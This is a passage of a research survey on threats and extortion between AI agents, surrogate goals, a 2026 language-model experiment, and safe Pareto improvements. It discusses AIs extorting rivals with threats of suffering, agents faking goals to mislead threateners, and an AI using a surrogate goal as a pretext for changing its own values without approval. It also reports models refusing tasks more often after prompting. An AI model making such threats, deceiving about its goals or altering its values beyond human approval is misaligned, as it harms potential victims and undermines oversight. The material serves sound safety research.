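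The surplus doesn't help if the view limits goods and bads separately. Goods then count for 1 however many there are. If bads have a matching floor of −1, executed threats easily reach it and the total is zero. If bads have no floor, using 1% of resources to carry out threats does ten times as much harm as the goods can offset. Forethought considers separate limits the more natural way to build a view with a ceiling, and thinks the view in the top row, which best survives threats, has serious problems.

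Views with separate limits are very sensitive to every source of suffering, though, so on these views something other than threats may ruin the future. Executed threats can't make the total any worse if there is a floor for bads and ordinary cruelty or neglect has already reached it, but they can if there is no floor.

The outcome is uncertain for views with no ceiling, because it depends on who controls the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up roughly 1% of the people whose preferences are proportional to resources. Suppose these altruists hold the correct view, control 1% of resources, and get nothing they value from everyone else. If bads and goods count equally, spending another 1% of resources on worst-case threats would cancel all the good they could do. The altruists would be better off if the same resources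 could serve both their goals and other people's, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely between views of this type.

Without such threats, they expect trade to produce a mostly-great future on every view except those that value resources in proportion.

### Harm done and resources handed over

Threats can reduce the value of the future even when nobody carries them out. In the running example, B loses 0.495 by giving in, and 1.1 if it refuses and A follows through. If B gave in nine times out of ten and A carried out the threat the other time, concessions would account for about four-fifths of B's average loss. But if A's threat were ten times as large, B would lose its whole 0.6 by giving in, and 10.1 if it refused and A followed through, leaving it at −9.5. Execution would then account for about two-thirds of B's average loss, even if it still happened only one time in ten.

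Someone who doesn't share B's values may see these losses differently. A concession moves resources from B's goals to A's. If A wants only paperclips, nearly everyone would regret this, but if A's goals are as worthwhile as B's, the world as a whole has lost nothing. Carrying out a threat to cause suffering, by contrast, creates something that almost every moral view counts as bad.

Concessions do more damage if they consistently take resources from the people with the best values. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear this will happen if those people are less willing to make threats themselves. Those who care most about the potential victims may also lose more because they will find it hardest to refuse demands. Every concession leaves them with less to spend on their own projects or to offer others in trade.

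Giving one agent all the power would remove the threats, since there would be nobody to extort. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider concentrated power one of the main obstacles to a good future, because the correct view is less likely to be represented when few people have a say.

### How likely it is

Many people doubt that extreme suffering on a vast scale will happen, because almost nobody wants it. Sotala and Gloor accept that people are more likely to optimise the future for things they value than for things they abhor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide also says that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents have reason to pursue other goals. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter contain extreme suffering, and on this view no powerful agent is trying to bring one about.

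Shulman, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, imagines civilisations that build matter optimised to produce pleasure or suffering. If the two are equally efficient to produce, even a slight tendency towards benevolence would mean more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilisation might create optimised suffering to extort those who want to prevent it. The possibility of extortion makes suffering on an astronomical scale more likely, even if pleasure still outweighs it.

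Threats give an AI a motive to create suffering even if it doesn't value suffering in itself. Sceptics have a strong case that an AI wouldn't value it, because few possible goals include suffering for its own sake. But extortion requires only that one powerful agent cares about suffering and another doesn't, which seems far more plausible. A paperclip maximiser would then have a reason to aim for the tiny share of possible outcomes that involve great suffering, because another agent badly wants to avoid them.

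The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article argues that s-risks as a whole may be fairly likely even if each scenario is improbable, because suffering could come about in many ways and only one of them has to happen. People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will occur. This supports concern about s-risks in general more than concern about threats, which are only one of the ways. An executed threat itself requires several things to happen together:

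1. At least two agents must have comparable power.
2. One must abhor something that the other doesn't mind creating.
3. The second must be able to make a believable threat.
4. It must decide to make one.
5. The threat must fail, and the threatener must carry it out.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all five would be about 3%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on several quantities that nobody has measured.

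Psychology might distort judgement in either direction. The 2016 article suggests that people are too optimistic about the future, partly because they avoid thinking about horrors. Baumann warns that a scenario described in detail can seem more representative than it is, and that all his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

There appears to be no published estimate of the probability that agents will carry out threats of this kind. The statements that come closest concern s-risks in general, and most of them are verbal:

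- An introduction from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, calls the probability of s-risks "not negligible".
- Baumann's typology deliberately leaves open how likely each type is, though it considers natural s-risks less worrying than the others.
- Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction.
- The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

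The last two are compatible if "s-risks" in Sotala and Gloor's claim includes milder outcomes and accidents, as their definition allows.

The 2016 article reports that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement estimated in private conversations that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. It doesn't report how they arrived at this ratio, and argues that it is far too high, because such an extreme ratio would need enormous evidence and leaves little room for causes of suffering that nobody has thought of. The article still accepts that happiness will probably exceed suffering in expectation, if extreme happiness is as good as extreme suffering is bad.

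The million-to-one estimate can hold only if executed threats are very unlikely or use very few resources. A future that spends 1% of its resources on them has a ratio of only 99 to 1. The expected ratio can stay near a million to one only if the chance of such a future is at most about one in 10,000.

### Compared with extinction

Whether preventing executed threats deserves more effort than preventing extinction depends partly on a person's exchange rate between happiness and suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 article points out that making survival more likely is good, by a person's own values, only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds their exchange rate. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering would not want humanity to survive into a future with a ratio of 99 to 1.

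In a rough comparison, a future without executed threats is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and executed threats use 1% of resources. If bads and goods count equally, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 50 times as much as reducing the chance of executed threats by one point. If bads count 100 times as much as goods, the two reductions are worth about the same. If threats would also use 10% of resources instead of 1%, reducing their chance by one point is worth roughly ten times as much as the same reduction in extinction risk.

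Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, would therefore usually give priority to preventing extinction. Sotala and Gloor note that these utilitarians might even accept astronomical suffering if it were unavoidable in achieving a larger amount of happiness. They would firmly reject only a future in which suffering outweighs happiness over the whole of history.

Other views give more weight to preventing suffering. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone with this second view could still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people already alive, but would not count happy future lives, however many, as a reason to prevent it.

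*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) reaches a similar priority from the ethics of risk, which asks when one person may expose another to danger. Knutsson compares driving fast to get an injured stranger to hospital with doing so to give someone a more intense pleasure. Both put pedestrians at risk, but only the first seems justified. He concludes that we should generally limit ourselves to measures against extinction that don't increase the risk of severe large-scale suffering. He doubts that positive value exists, though his analysis doesn't depend on this. He also suggests that ideas that favour carrying out threats are a plausible risk factor for s-risks.

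Moral uncertainty can support prioritizing either extinction risks or s-risks. Preventing extinction gives later generations time to work out what matters and act on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that avoiding s-risks preserves the same opportunity, because futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values no longer guide what happens. The guide also suggests that s-risks may be easier to reduce, since few people are working on them and reducing them might require solving only part of the problem of controlling AI.

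Sotala and Gloor recommend that people focused on preventing extinction and people focused on preventing astronomical suffering look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, so that they don't work against each other. Making AI systems more likely to share human values may not always qualify. It should make extinction less likely, but if it succeeds with some powerful systems and fails with others, the compassionate ones would face rivals with a reason to threaten them.

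## Surrogate goals that draw threats away from real harms

A surrogate goal is meant for cases where A has already bound itself to carry out its threat, so refusing doesn't protect B. B adds a new goal to its old ones, chosen so that nothing important is lost if someone frustrates it, and treats a threat to that goal as seriously as a threat to create suffering. A can then threaten the new goal instead, and B is as likely to concede as before, but the threat A carries out if the talks fail is harmless.

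Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research guide *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann heard about it from him, and in 2017 coined the name and published the first account in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere, which frightens her as much as death does. If she refuses to pay and he follows through, she is horrified but still alive.

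People can't easily change their values to adopt a surrogate goal. Baumann wonders whether outrage at the burning of flags or holy books might be an accidental human example, standing in for concern about the country or religion itself, but admits that this is debatable. Surrogate goals suit AI systems better, because designers could include them from the start.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that developers should keep an AI's design far away from any design that would cause a "hyperexistential" catastrophe, meaning something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He imagines an AI that contains an exact description of human values, built by people who aren't sure they have solved the problem of making it pursue those values. According to Baumann, Yudkowsky discussed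 adding a surrogate goal to stop such an AI from maximising disvalue, but rejected the idea. Baumann is concerned about a hostile rival and Yudkowsky about a faulty design, but in both cases the surrogate goal is meant to make the outcome the AI ranks worst a trivial one for people.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked whether any utility function leads to good outcomes when an agent maximises it and avoids bad ones when an agent minimises it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested choosing two excellent outcomes, scoring one at 1 and the other at −1, and scoring everything else at 0. Under certain assumptions about which gambles an agent can create, an agent that minimised this function, whether by mistake or through malice, would still produce something excellent. Baumann mentions a similar extension of surrogate goals, in which Alice dreads something that her original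 self would have loved, so Bob would do something good by her original values if he carried out his threat. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

### How the deflection works

DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as a claim that, unless the target concedes, the threatener will bring about an outcome that would leave the threatener worse off but not damage the target's original goal. The threatener will choose a surrogate threat over a real one if it works equally well and carrying it out would harm the threatener slightly less.

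The Center on Long-Term Risk's condition for a surrogate goal to draw threats away from real harms is concession equivalence. Suppose A could make either of two equally credible threats against B, and that carrying out the real one would be α (alpha) times as bad for A as carrying out the surrogate one. B's policy is α-concession-equivalent if B is equally likely to concede to both, whatever A demands. If α is exactly 1, A has no reason to prefer either threat and might still choose the real one. If α is slightly above 1, A does better with the surrogate threat. B needs only a policy for answering threats, not a broad change in its values.

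The running example, whose numbers are all invented, shows what each side gains. A commits 0.01 of all resources to harming B by 1 and demands 1.095 of the merger's 1.2. Suppose B concedes 90% of the time, and A carries out the threat the other 10%. B now adopts a policy of responding to A's spending 0.0099 on platinum spheres exactly as it would to A's spending 0.01 on suffering, which makes α about 1.01. The table also includes a threat ten times as large, which gets A the whole merger when it works. B's payoffs are measured by its original values.

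| A's threat | A if B refuses | B if B refuses | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 0.01 on suffering | 0.4900 | −0.5 | 1.0345 | 0.04 |
| Spend 0.0099 on spheres | 0.4901 | 0.5 | 1.0345 (higher by 0.00001) | 0.14 |
| Spend 0.1 on suffering | 0.4000 | −9.5 | 1.1200 | −0.95 |
| Spend 0.099 on spheres | 0.4010 | 0.5 | 1.1201 | 0.05 |

A does very slightly better by threatening to build spheres, so it switches. B is better off by 0.1 on average against the smaller threat and by 1 against the larger one. Nobody suffers if the talks fail, although A wastes some resources and both lose the merger.

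B still gives up most of its share. It would have received 0.6 without any threat, but it expects only 0.14 when A makes the smaller threat against the surrogate goal. Baumann says explicitly that surrogate goals don't stop extortion from transferring resources or making a malicious agent more powerful. They address only what happens when a threat is carried out.

This makes surrogate goals more valuable to someone worried about the worst outcomes than to someone worried about who controls the resources. In the earlier illustration, a future in which agents spent 1% of resources on executed threats was worth −0.01 if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods. If they spent that 1% on spheres instead, the future would be worth 0.99. But if the best altruists gave in to every threat, they would lose just as much with surrogate goals as without them.

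B loses the protection if it refuses threats to create spheres more often than threats to create suffering. If it conceded to the suffering threat 90% of the time and to the sphere threat only 50% of the time, A would threaten suffering, because the protection depends on A doing no worse by threatening spheres.

For the same reason, a surrogate goal gives A nothing to resent. Baumann calls a change "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats less attractive, "threatener-friendly" if it makes them more attractive, and "threatener-neutral" if it does neither. A policy of refusal is threatener-hostile because it reduces what threateners can expect to gain. They may punish such policies to discourage others from adopting them, and the punishment would fall on what the target really cares about. A threatener-friendly change invites more extortion, so Baumann recommends aiming for neutrality. He doesn't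 rule out refusal, but suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

### Choosing the goal

An agent with a badly chosen surrogate goal may waste effort on it or fail to attract threats to it. Baumann chose a sphere of an odd size because such spheres practically never occur, so Alice can ignore them in ordinary life. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she cares about the sphere only if someone makes it as part of a threat. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from honest trade, which Baumann expects to be difficult.

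The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could attack both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Even if the goals were unrelated, he might threaten both to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal that can be frustrated to any degree, for example by making Alice's dread grow with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wanted to raise the stakes could then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life.

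The hardest part may be keeping threats against the surrogate goal as attractive as threats against the real one when circumstances change. New mining technology might make platinum spheres easier to produce, or other industries might use up the platinum. Bob might also prefer sphere threats from the start because death threats are illegal. Baumann suggests that the agent could adopt a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation instead of a single fixed one. An agent could also declare that it dreads whatever surrogate it would choose if it could work out all the details. But nobody can threaten an undefined goal, so threateners might return to the real one unless they could also work out which surrogate the agent would choose.

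More problems arise when several agents share an aversion. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live. A threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family, whereas a threat to make the sphere she dreads frightens only her, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. If the relatives all dread the same sphere, a cousin who hardly knows her may have to spend resources preventing threats that would not otherwise have involved him. Baumann's ideal is a mapping that makes surrogates as similar to each other as the original goals are. It is unclear how agents would agree on one, since the choice of surrogates is arbitrary and some agents might gain by choosing differently. Two lone rivals negotiating a merger would avoid most of this, because A has only one target.

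### Why a threatener might still aim at the real goal

The table assumes B knows what each threat would cost A. Suppose B thinks that the threat of suffering would cost A 0.01, but A privately knows it would cost only 0.008. Spheres costing 0.0099 would then cost A more than suffering, so A threatens suffering. B could avoid this by being more generous and setting α above 1.25. The equivalent spheres would then cost A less than 0.008, and A would switch to spheres.

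Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) describes this problem and the resulting trade-off. A more generous surrogate is more likely to attract the threat but worsens the target's bargaining position. Without private information, an infinitesimal concession would be enough to attract the threat.

How much B loses by being generous depends on the harm-to-cost ratio. Under the Nash rule, a threat that costs A *c* and harms B by *h* moves (*h* − *c*) / 2 from B to A. If the harm is 1 and α is 2, B responds to spheres costing A 0.005 as it would to suffering costing A 0.01, and the amount that moves rises from 0.495 to 0.4975. That increase is small compared with the harm avoided. But if the real threat would cost A 0.1 and harm B by only 0.12, an α of 2 raises the amount from 0.01 to 0.035, and A might start making threats that it otherwise wouldn't. B therefore seems to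 lose least from generosity where disvalue threats are most dangerous.

Baumann later modelled the problem in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). The target can give in, which transfers an amount *R* to the threatener. If it refuses, the threatener can either do nothing, leaving both at 0, or carry out the threat, in which case the target loses *T* and the threatener loses *C*. The model focuses on the threatener's private knowledge of *C*, which may include damage to its reputation or the reactions of third parties. These effects can differ greatly between a threat to create suffering and a threat to make the spheres named in the surrogate goal. Other agents might punish the threatener for creating suffering but only laugh at it for making spheres, or it might gain a fearsome reputation from the former and none from the latter. The target would have to allow for these effects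 without knowing how large they are.

*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) treats ordinary uncertainty as a separate difficulty. Even if neither side has secrets and both know how unsure the other is, they may misjudge each other, which makes it hard to draw threats to the surrogate without making threats more attractive overall.

A surrogate goal can also fail if the threatener values the harm for its own sake, even slightly. Suppose A values each unit of harm to B at 0.005. Carrying out the real threat then lowers A's utility by only 0.005 overall, so A prefers spheres only if α is above 2. If A values each unit of harm at 0.01, carrying out the real threat doesn't lower its utility at all, and no value of α is high enough.

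#### Convincing the threatener

A surrogate goal works only if A believes B has it, because A chooses its threat based on what it believes about B. B might consider only pretending to dread spheres, since it could then easily ignore a threat to create them. But if A realized B was pretending, it would threaten suffering instead. A would also threaten suffering if B had really adopted the goal but A thought B was pretending. Baumann points out that B would then be no worse off than if it had never adopted the goal, since it would respond to the threat in the same way.

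Once Alice has the surrogate goal of avoiding spheres, she has a reason to hide it, because disclosing it invites threats. It is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. Baumann expects this problem to shrink with advanced AI, since a threatener might run a faithful simulation of its target to check its goals. Rivals in a merger have to reveal their goals to each other anyway.

Agents that can't inspect each other have to judge goals by behaviour, but a surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with anything else. Someone who constantly avoids danger evidently wants to live, while someone who never does anything about platinum spheres gives no evidence of dreading them. Alice could spend some of her money on preventing spheres to show that she dreads them, but that is the sort of waste she wanted to avoid.

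Threateners may also judge a target by what others of its kind care about. In a fight, your opponent punches you in the face because people generally hate it, without having studied you. If you announce that you would mind a tap on the chest even more, the opponent won't believe you. Baumann suggests that this may partly explain why people rarely seem to have surrogate goals, since a whole population would have to adopt one together. A punch can also knock you out and stop you fighting back, which a tap on the chest can't do. Disvalue threats in a merger may be easier to replace with a surrogate, because A gains nothing from the suffering beyond its effect on B's decision.

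Some threateners will ignore the surrogate, perhaps because they are too incompetent to notice it. B could concede less often to real threats, which would give a competent A a stronger reason to threaten the surrogate instead. But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* points out that if A keeps threatening suffering anyway, B will have changed how it responds to real threats, perhaps in a way its designers would regret. A gentler approach is to set DiGiovanni's α well above 1, which can also compensate A for the risk that B won't react to the surrogate threat as promised.

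### Keeping the goal, and adopting it early enough

Yudkowsky rejected the patch because an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. After the change, Alice dreads spheres for their own sake, so she has the same reason to guard against sphere threats as she had to guard against death threats. She may therefore shift her dread to another object or delete it. If she deletes it, Bob goes back to threatening her life.

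Baumann doesn't think this problem is insurmountable. Alice could commit to making no further changes, for instance by caring about keeping her new values. He concedes that it isn't clear how to do this well, because an agent that can never change its utility function may later discover a good reason to. An agent that follows updateless decision theory might not need to modify itself at all. It would take threats against spheres seriously because that was the best policy by its original values, so it wouldn't have a new goal that it might later want to remove.

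The order of an agent's commitments also matters. Suppose B decides how to respond only after it knows that A will threaten spheres. By B's original values, refusing leaves it with 0.5 and conceding leaves it with 0.105, so B will instruct its successor to refuse every time. A can foresee this, so it threatens suffering instead. If B adopts the surrogate goal before deciding, the agent that makes the decision dreads the spheres and does not want to provoke A.

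DiGiovanni argues that an agent that feels threatened by spheres won't inflate its demands, but one that knows the threats are harmless might. He therefore says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The problem could begin long before the bargaining. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, imagines someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. If they expect a surrogate goal to protect them and so make bolder decisions in the meantime, for example about how to train their AI systems, the goal no longer leaves the bargaining unchanged.

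Developers might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A company might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans. He thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, but an AI with bad intentions could use a surrogate goal as a pretext for changing its values, so the wording of the exception would matter.

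### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej, Jesse Clifton and Vincent Conitzer reported in April 2026 that they had tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiment on the subject. The goal was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. They wanted a model to respond to "do this or I'll burn $100" exactly as it would respond to "do this or I'll spend $100 on hurting your business", which corresponds to an α of 1.

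GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then checked and mostly had to correct. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener might, for example, threaten to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. A model should ignore this version, because if it gives in, it might be giving in to anything that sounds like a threat.

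In early trials, models often responded to threats in ways that weren't worth imitating. Some never gave in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that training text contains few truly pointless threats, since someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves probably has a reason to think it will work. They therefore wrote detailed instructions on which threats deserve a concession, and asked each model for 20 answers to each scenario to estimate how often it would give in.

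They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt this one, with examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and situations without threats.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats the way it, or a stronger model, answers ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a separate request asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and another asks for a response to the rewritten version.
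- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

If a model's input shows that a threat targets the surrogate, the model may give in less because nobody would get hurt. With the three-step method's separate requests, the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat. If the detection and rewriting were perfect, its response would match its usual behaviour. Like Baumann's dormant goal, the surrogate has no influence unless the model detects a threat.

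The researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's public service in April 2024, using 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on answers from GPT-4.

The main measure was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change and how often it had given in to ordinary threats before. An average of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the smallest gap, with the three-step method just behind, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across models, but GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

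The methods were not meant to change how models respond to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning and the three-step method changed these responses so little that their estimated errors were below zero, which is possible because the researchers subtracted the error they expected from random sampling. Simple prompting did change these responses. It also had inconsistent effects on how often models gave in to pointless threats, whereas the other methods generally did well.

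The clearest differences were in side effects. To test whether a model would start protecting money for its own sake, the researchers had GPT-4 generate scenarios, such as accidents and art performances, in which banknotes might burn but nobody was making a threat. After filtering, 1,216 remained. The figures below are rough conversions from squared errors.

| Method | Typical change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat |
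|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with the model reasoning before it answers | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, with no reasoning | More than 10 points |

The researchers thought that a change of more than 10 points would usually be unacceptable. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method made little or no difference. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. It also made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and personality. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it matched the intended responses almost as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

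The experiment shows that a language model can come close to concession equivalence in simple cases. It doesn't test whether threats would move to the surrogate, because the threats were written in advance. No threatener chose between burning money and doing harm, decided whether to believe in the surrogate goal, or tried to word a threat so that the detection step would miss it. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the refusals and exact error figures may be a poor guide to current systems.

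The scenarios also made translation easy, because every surrogate threat had one obvious ordinary counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real target of a smear campaign might run advertisements to counter it, while burning money leaves nothing to counter. A threat that involves a third party has no obvious equivalent either. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could directly measure how much other agents extract from a model with each kind of threat. This would better show whether A loses anything by leaving the real harm alone, which is the question that matters to A.

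## Agreements that limit the damage when bargaining fails

A surrogate goal makes a failed threat less harmful by changing what one agent cares about. Two rivals could get a similar result without changing their goals by agreeing that, if bargaining failed, they would accept an outcome less destructive than the one they had threatened. They would still bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement.

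An agreement of this sort can be a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and it is "safe" if it does so whatever strategies the parties started with. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who delegate a negotiation to representatives and can't predict how those representatives will play.

### What makes an improvement safe

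Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, state the idea formally. The parties face a game *G* and could agree to play another game, *G′*, instead. Nobody knows how either game would end, but the parties may know how the two endings are related. For example, they may know that if *G* would end in a war, *G′* would end in a smaller one. *G′* is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if it meets two conditions:

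- Whatever the outcome of *G* would have been, the corresponding outcome of *G′* is at least as good for every party.
- For at least one possible outcome of *G*, the corresponding outcome of *G′* is better for somebody.

Two assumptions connect the outcomes. First, players never choose an action if another is better for them no matter what the others do, so deleting the worse action doesn't change the outcome. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

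DiGiovanni's broader definition of a safe Pareto improvement can apply to any change in the parties' strategies. If **p** is the list of strategies they would have used and **f** is the change, then **f** qualifies if every party does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**, for every **p** in the set under consideration.

Rivals can agree to limit the damage from conflict without agreeing on what is fair, as a game of Chicken illustrates. Suppose a crash is worth −9 to each driver. If one drives straight while the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is also worth 3 to each on average. But if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss. No compromise can satisfy both, because their payoffs never total more than 6. An agreement that only makes a crash less bad doesn't require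 either driver to lower their expectations. Likewise, Kokotajlo's two AIs, which have different standards of fairness and punish anyone who violates them, could keep their standards and agree only to punish each other less destructively.

### Renegotiating after a failure

DiGiovanni applies this idea to the earlier example of a moderate, who demands 50% whatever happens, and a hawk, who demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if refused. They are negotiating over a successor's values, and each will try to take over if they don't agree. They simultaneously submit their strategies to a central server as programs that can read each other.

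Each agent could instead submit a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it still makes its original demand.
3. If the demands are incompatible, it proposes an outcome that is better for both than the one they are heading for.
4. If the two proposals match, both agents carry out the proposal. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

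Here both agents would propose that each attempt a takeover without a doomsday device. The moderate still demands 50% and the hawk still demands 80%, so the talks still fail and they still fight. But the hawk has no use for the device once its threat has failed, so both prefer to fight without it.

In the running example, which uses invented numbers, B's refusal leaves A with 0.49 and B with −0.5. If both had agreed that A would not carry out the harm after a failed negotiation, each would keep its half and get 0.5. The agreement would gain A 0.01 and B 1, provided that B was going to refuse anyway.

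DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player who can submit programs like these always does at least as well by adding renegotiation to its strategy, under the mild assumption that nobody punishes a player merely for being willing to renegotiate. Renegotiation changes the outcome only if the two programs agree on an improvement, in which case both players gain.

### Simulated wars and token games

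Rivals could also bargain as before but agree that, if the talks fail, they will simulate the war and abide by the outcome instead of fighting. For example, two parties disputing a territory could hold a lottery that gives each a chance of winning the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and "counting coup", the practice among some Native American peoples of winning honour by touching an enemy, as imperfect historical precedents.

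Simulated war works better for disputes over territory than for disputes involving disvalue threats. The loser of a simulated war can hand over the territory, but carrying out a disvalue threat transfers nothing to the threatener, so the only result the parties could honour is the harm the simulation was meant to avoid. They would also have to leave the victims out of the simulation, because a detailed enough simulation of suffering minds might itself involve suffering.

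A token game is another substitute. The players write their moves on paper and reveal them together. The moves matter only because the players have committed in advance to take particular real actions depending on the result.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim either the whole seaway, including the other's waters, or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with its navy or with a diplomatic announcement. A country that claims the whole seaway when the other doesn't provokes international outrage, so claiming only the disputed part is better for each country whatever the other does. The dispute then resembles Chicken, and if both countries send their navies, they fight.

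If both countries expect to get about 5 by sending a navy while the other only makes an announcement, no single agreement can satisfy both, because their payoffs never total more than 7. But they can play a token game and then hold a lottery over real outcomes, including ones in which both claim the whole seaway. They would never reach those outcomes on their own, but some have higher total payoffs. Under this arrangement, each country's payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2.

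| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Average payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both make announcements | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other makes an announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

For the last case, Sauerberg and Oesterheld report −5.5, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with equal chances of joint control and war. Neither country does worse in any row, and the payoffs keep the same relative spacing, so the countries should play the token game as they would have played the real one. A real chance of war has to remain to preserve these incentives.

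The token game is easier to enforce than instructing a delegate to pursue altered goals. An observer can see afterwards whether the countries kept their promise, so a court or concern for reputation could enforce it, whereas it is hard to check what a delegate really wants. This advantage matters less to two lone superintelligences, which have no court above them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study two other commitments that observers can check afterwards:

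- **Disarmament.** Players promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all large games. For token games with lotteries, a computer can decide this efficiently.
- **Acting on a revealed default.** Players prove what they would have done and commit to a joint action that depends on it. If all of them can do this, an improvement exists whenever they might otherwise reach an outcome that could be better for someone at nobody's expense.

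Token games wouldn't help in the running example. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game, no token game of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement if the players might reach two or more different efficient outcomes. In an efficient outcome, neither player's payoff can rise without the other's falling, so the token game must leave both payoffs unchanged. Fixing a player's payoffs in two such outcomes fixes that player's whole payoff scale. A and B might reach an even merger, worth 0.6 to each, or a merger under threat, worth 1.095 to A and 0.105 to B. Both are efficient, so the token game can't raise B's −0.5 without changing the incentives. A and B would have to reveal their defaults or renegotiate instead.

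### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested how widely the approach applies. They extended token games by letting players also commit to destroy some of their own value, pay each other, or trade with an outside party. They generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. After removing actions that no sensible player would choose, they checked whether each type of commitment could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

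| Type of commitment | Share of games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| Giving delegates different goals | 6.4% |
| Giving delegates different goals, with payments | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game, with players destroying some of their own value | 10.6% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% |

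Token games with payments also produced the largest gains. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that the best token game with payments raised the players' combined payoff by an average of 0.151, compared with 0.046 for a plain token game. These averages include a gain of zero for cases where no improvement existed. Results were similar when they drew payoffs from a bell curve.

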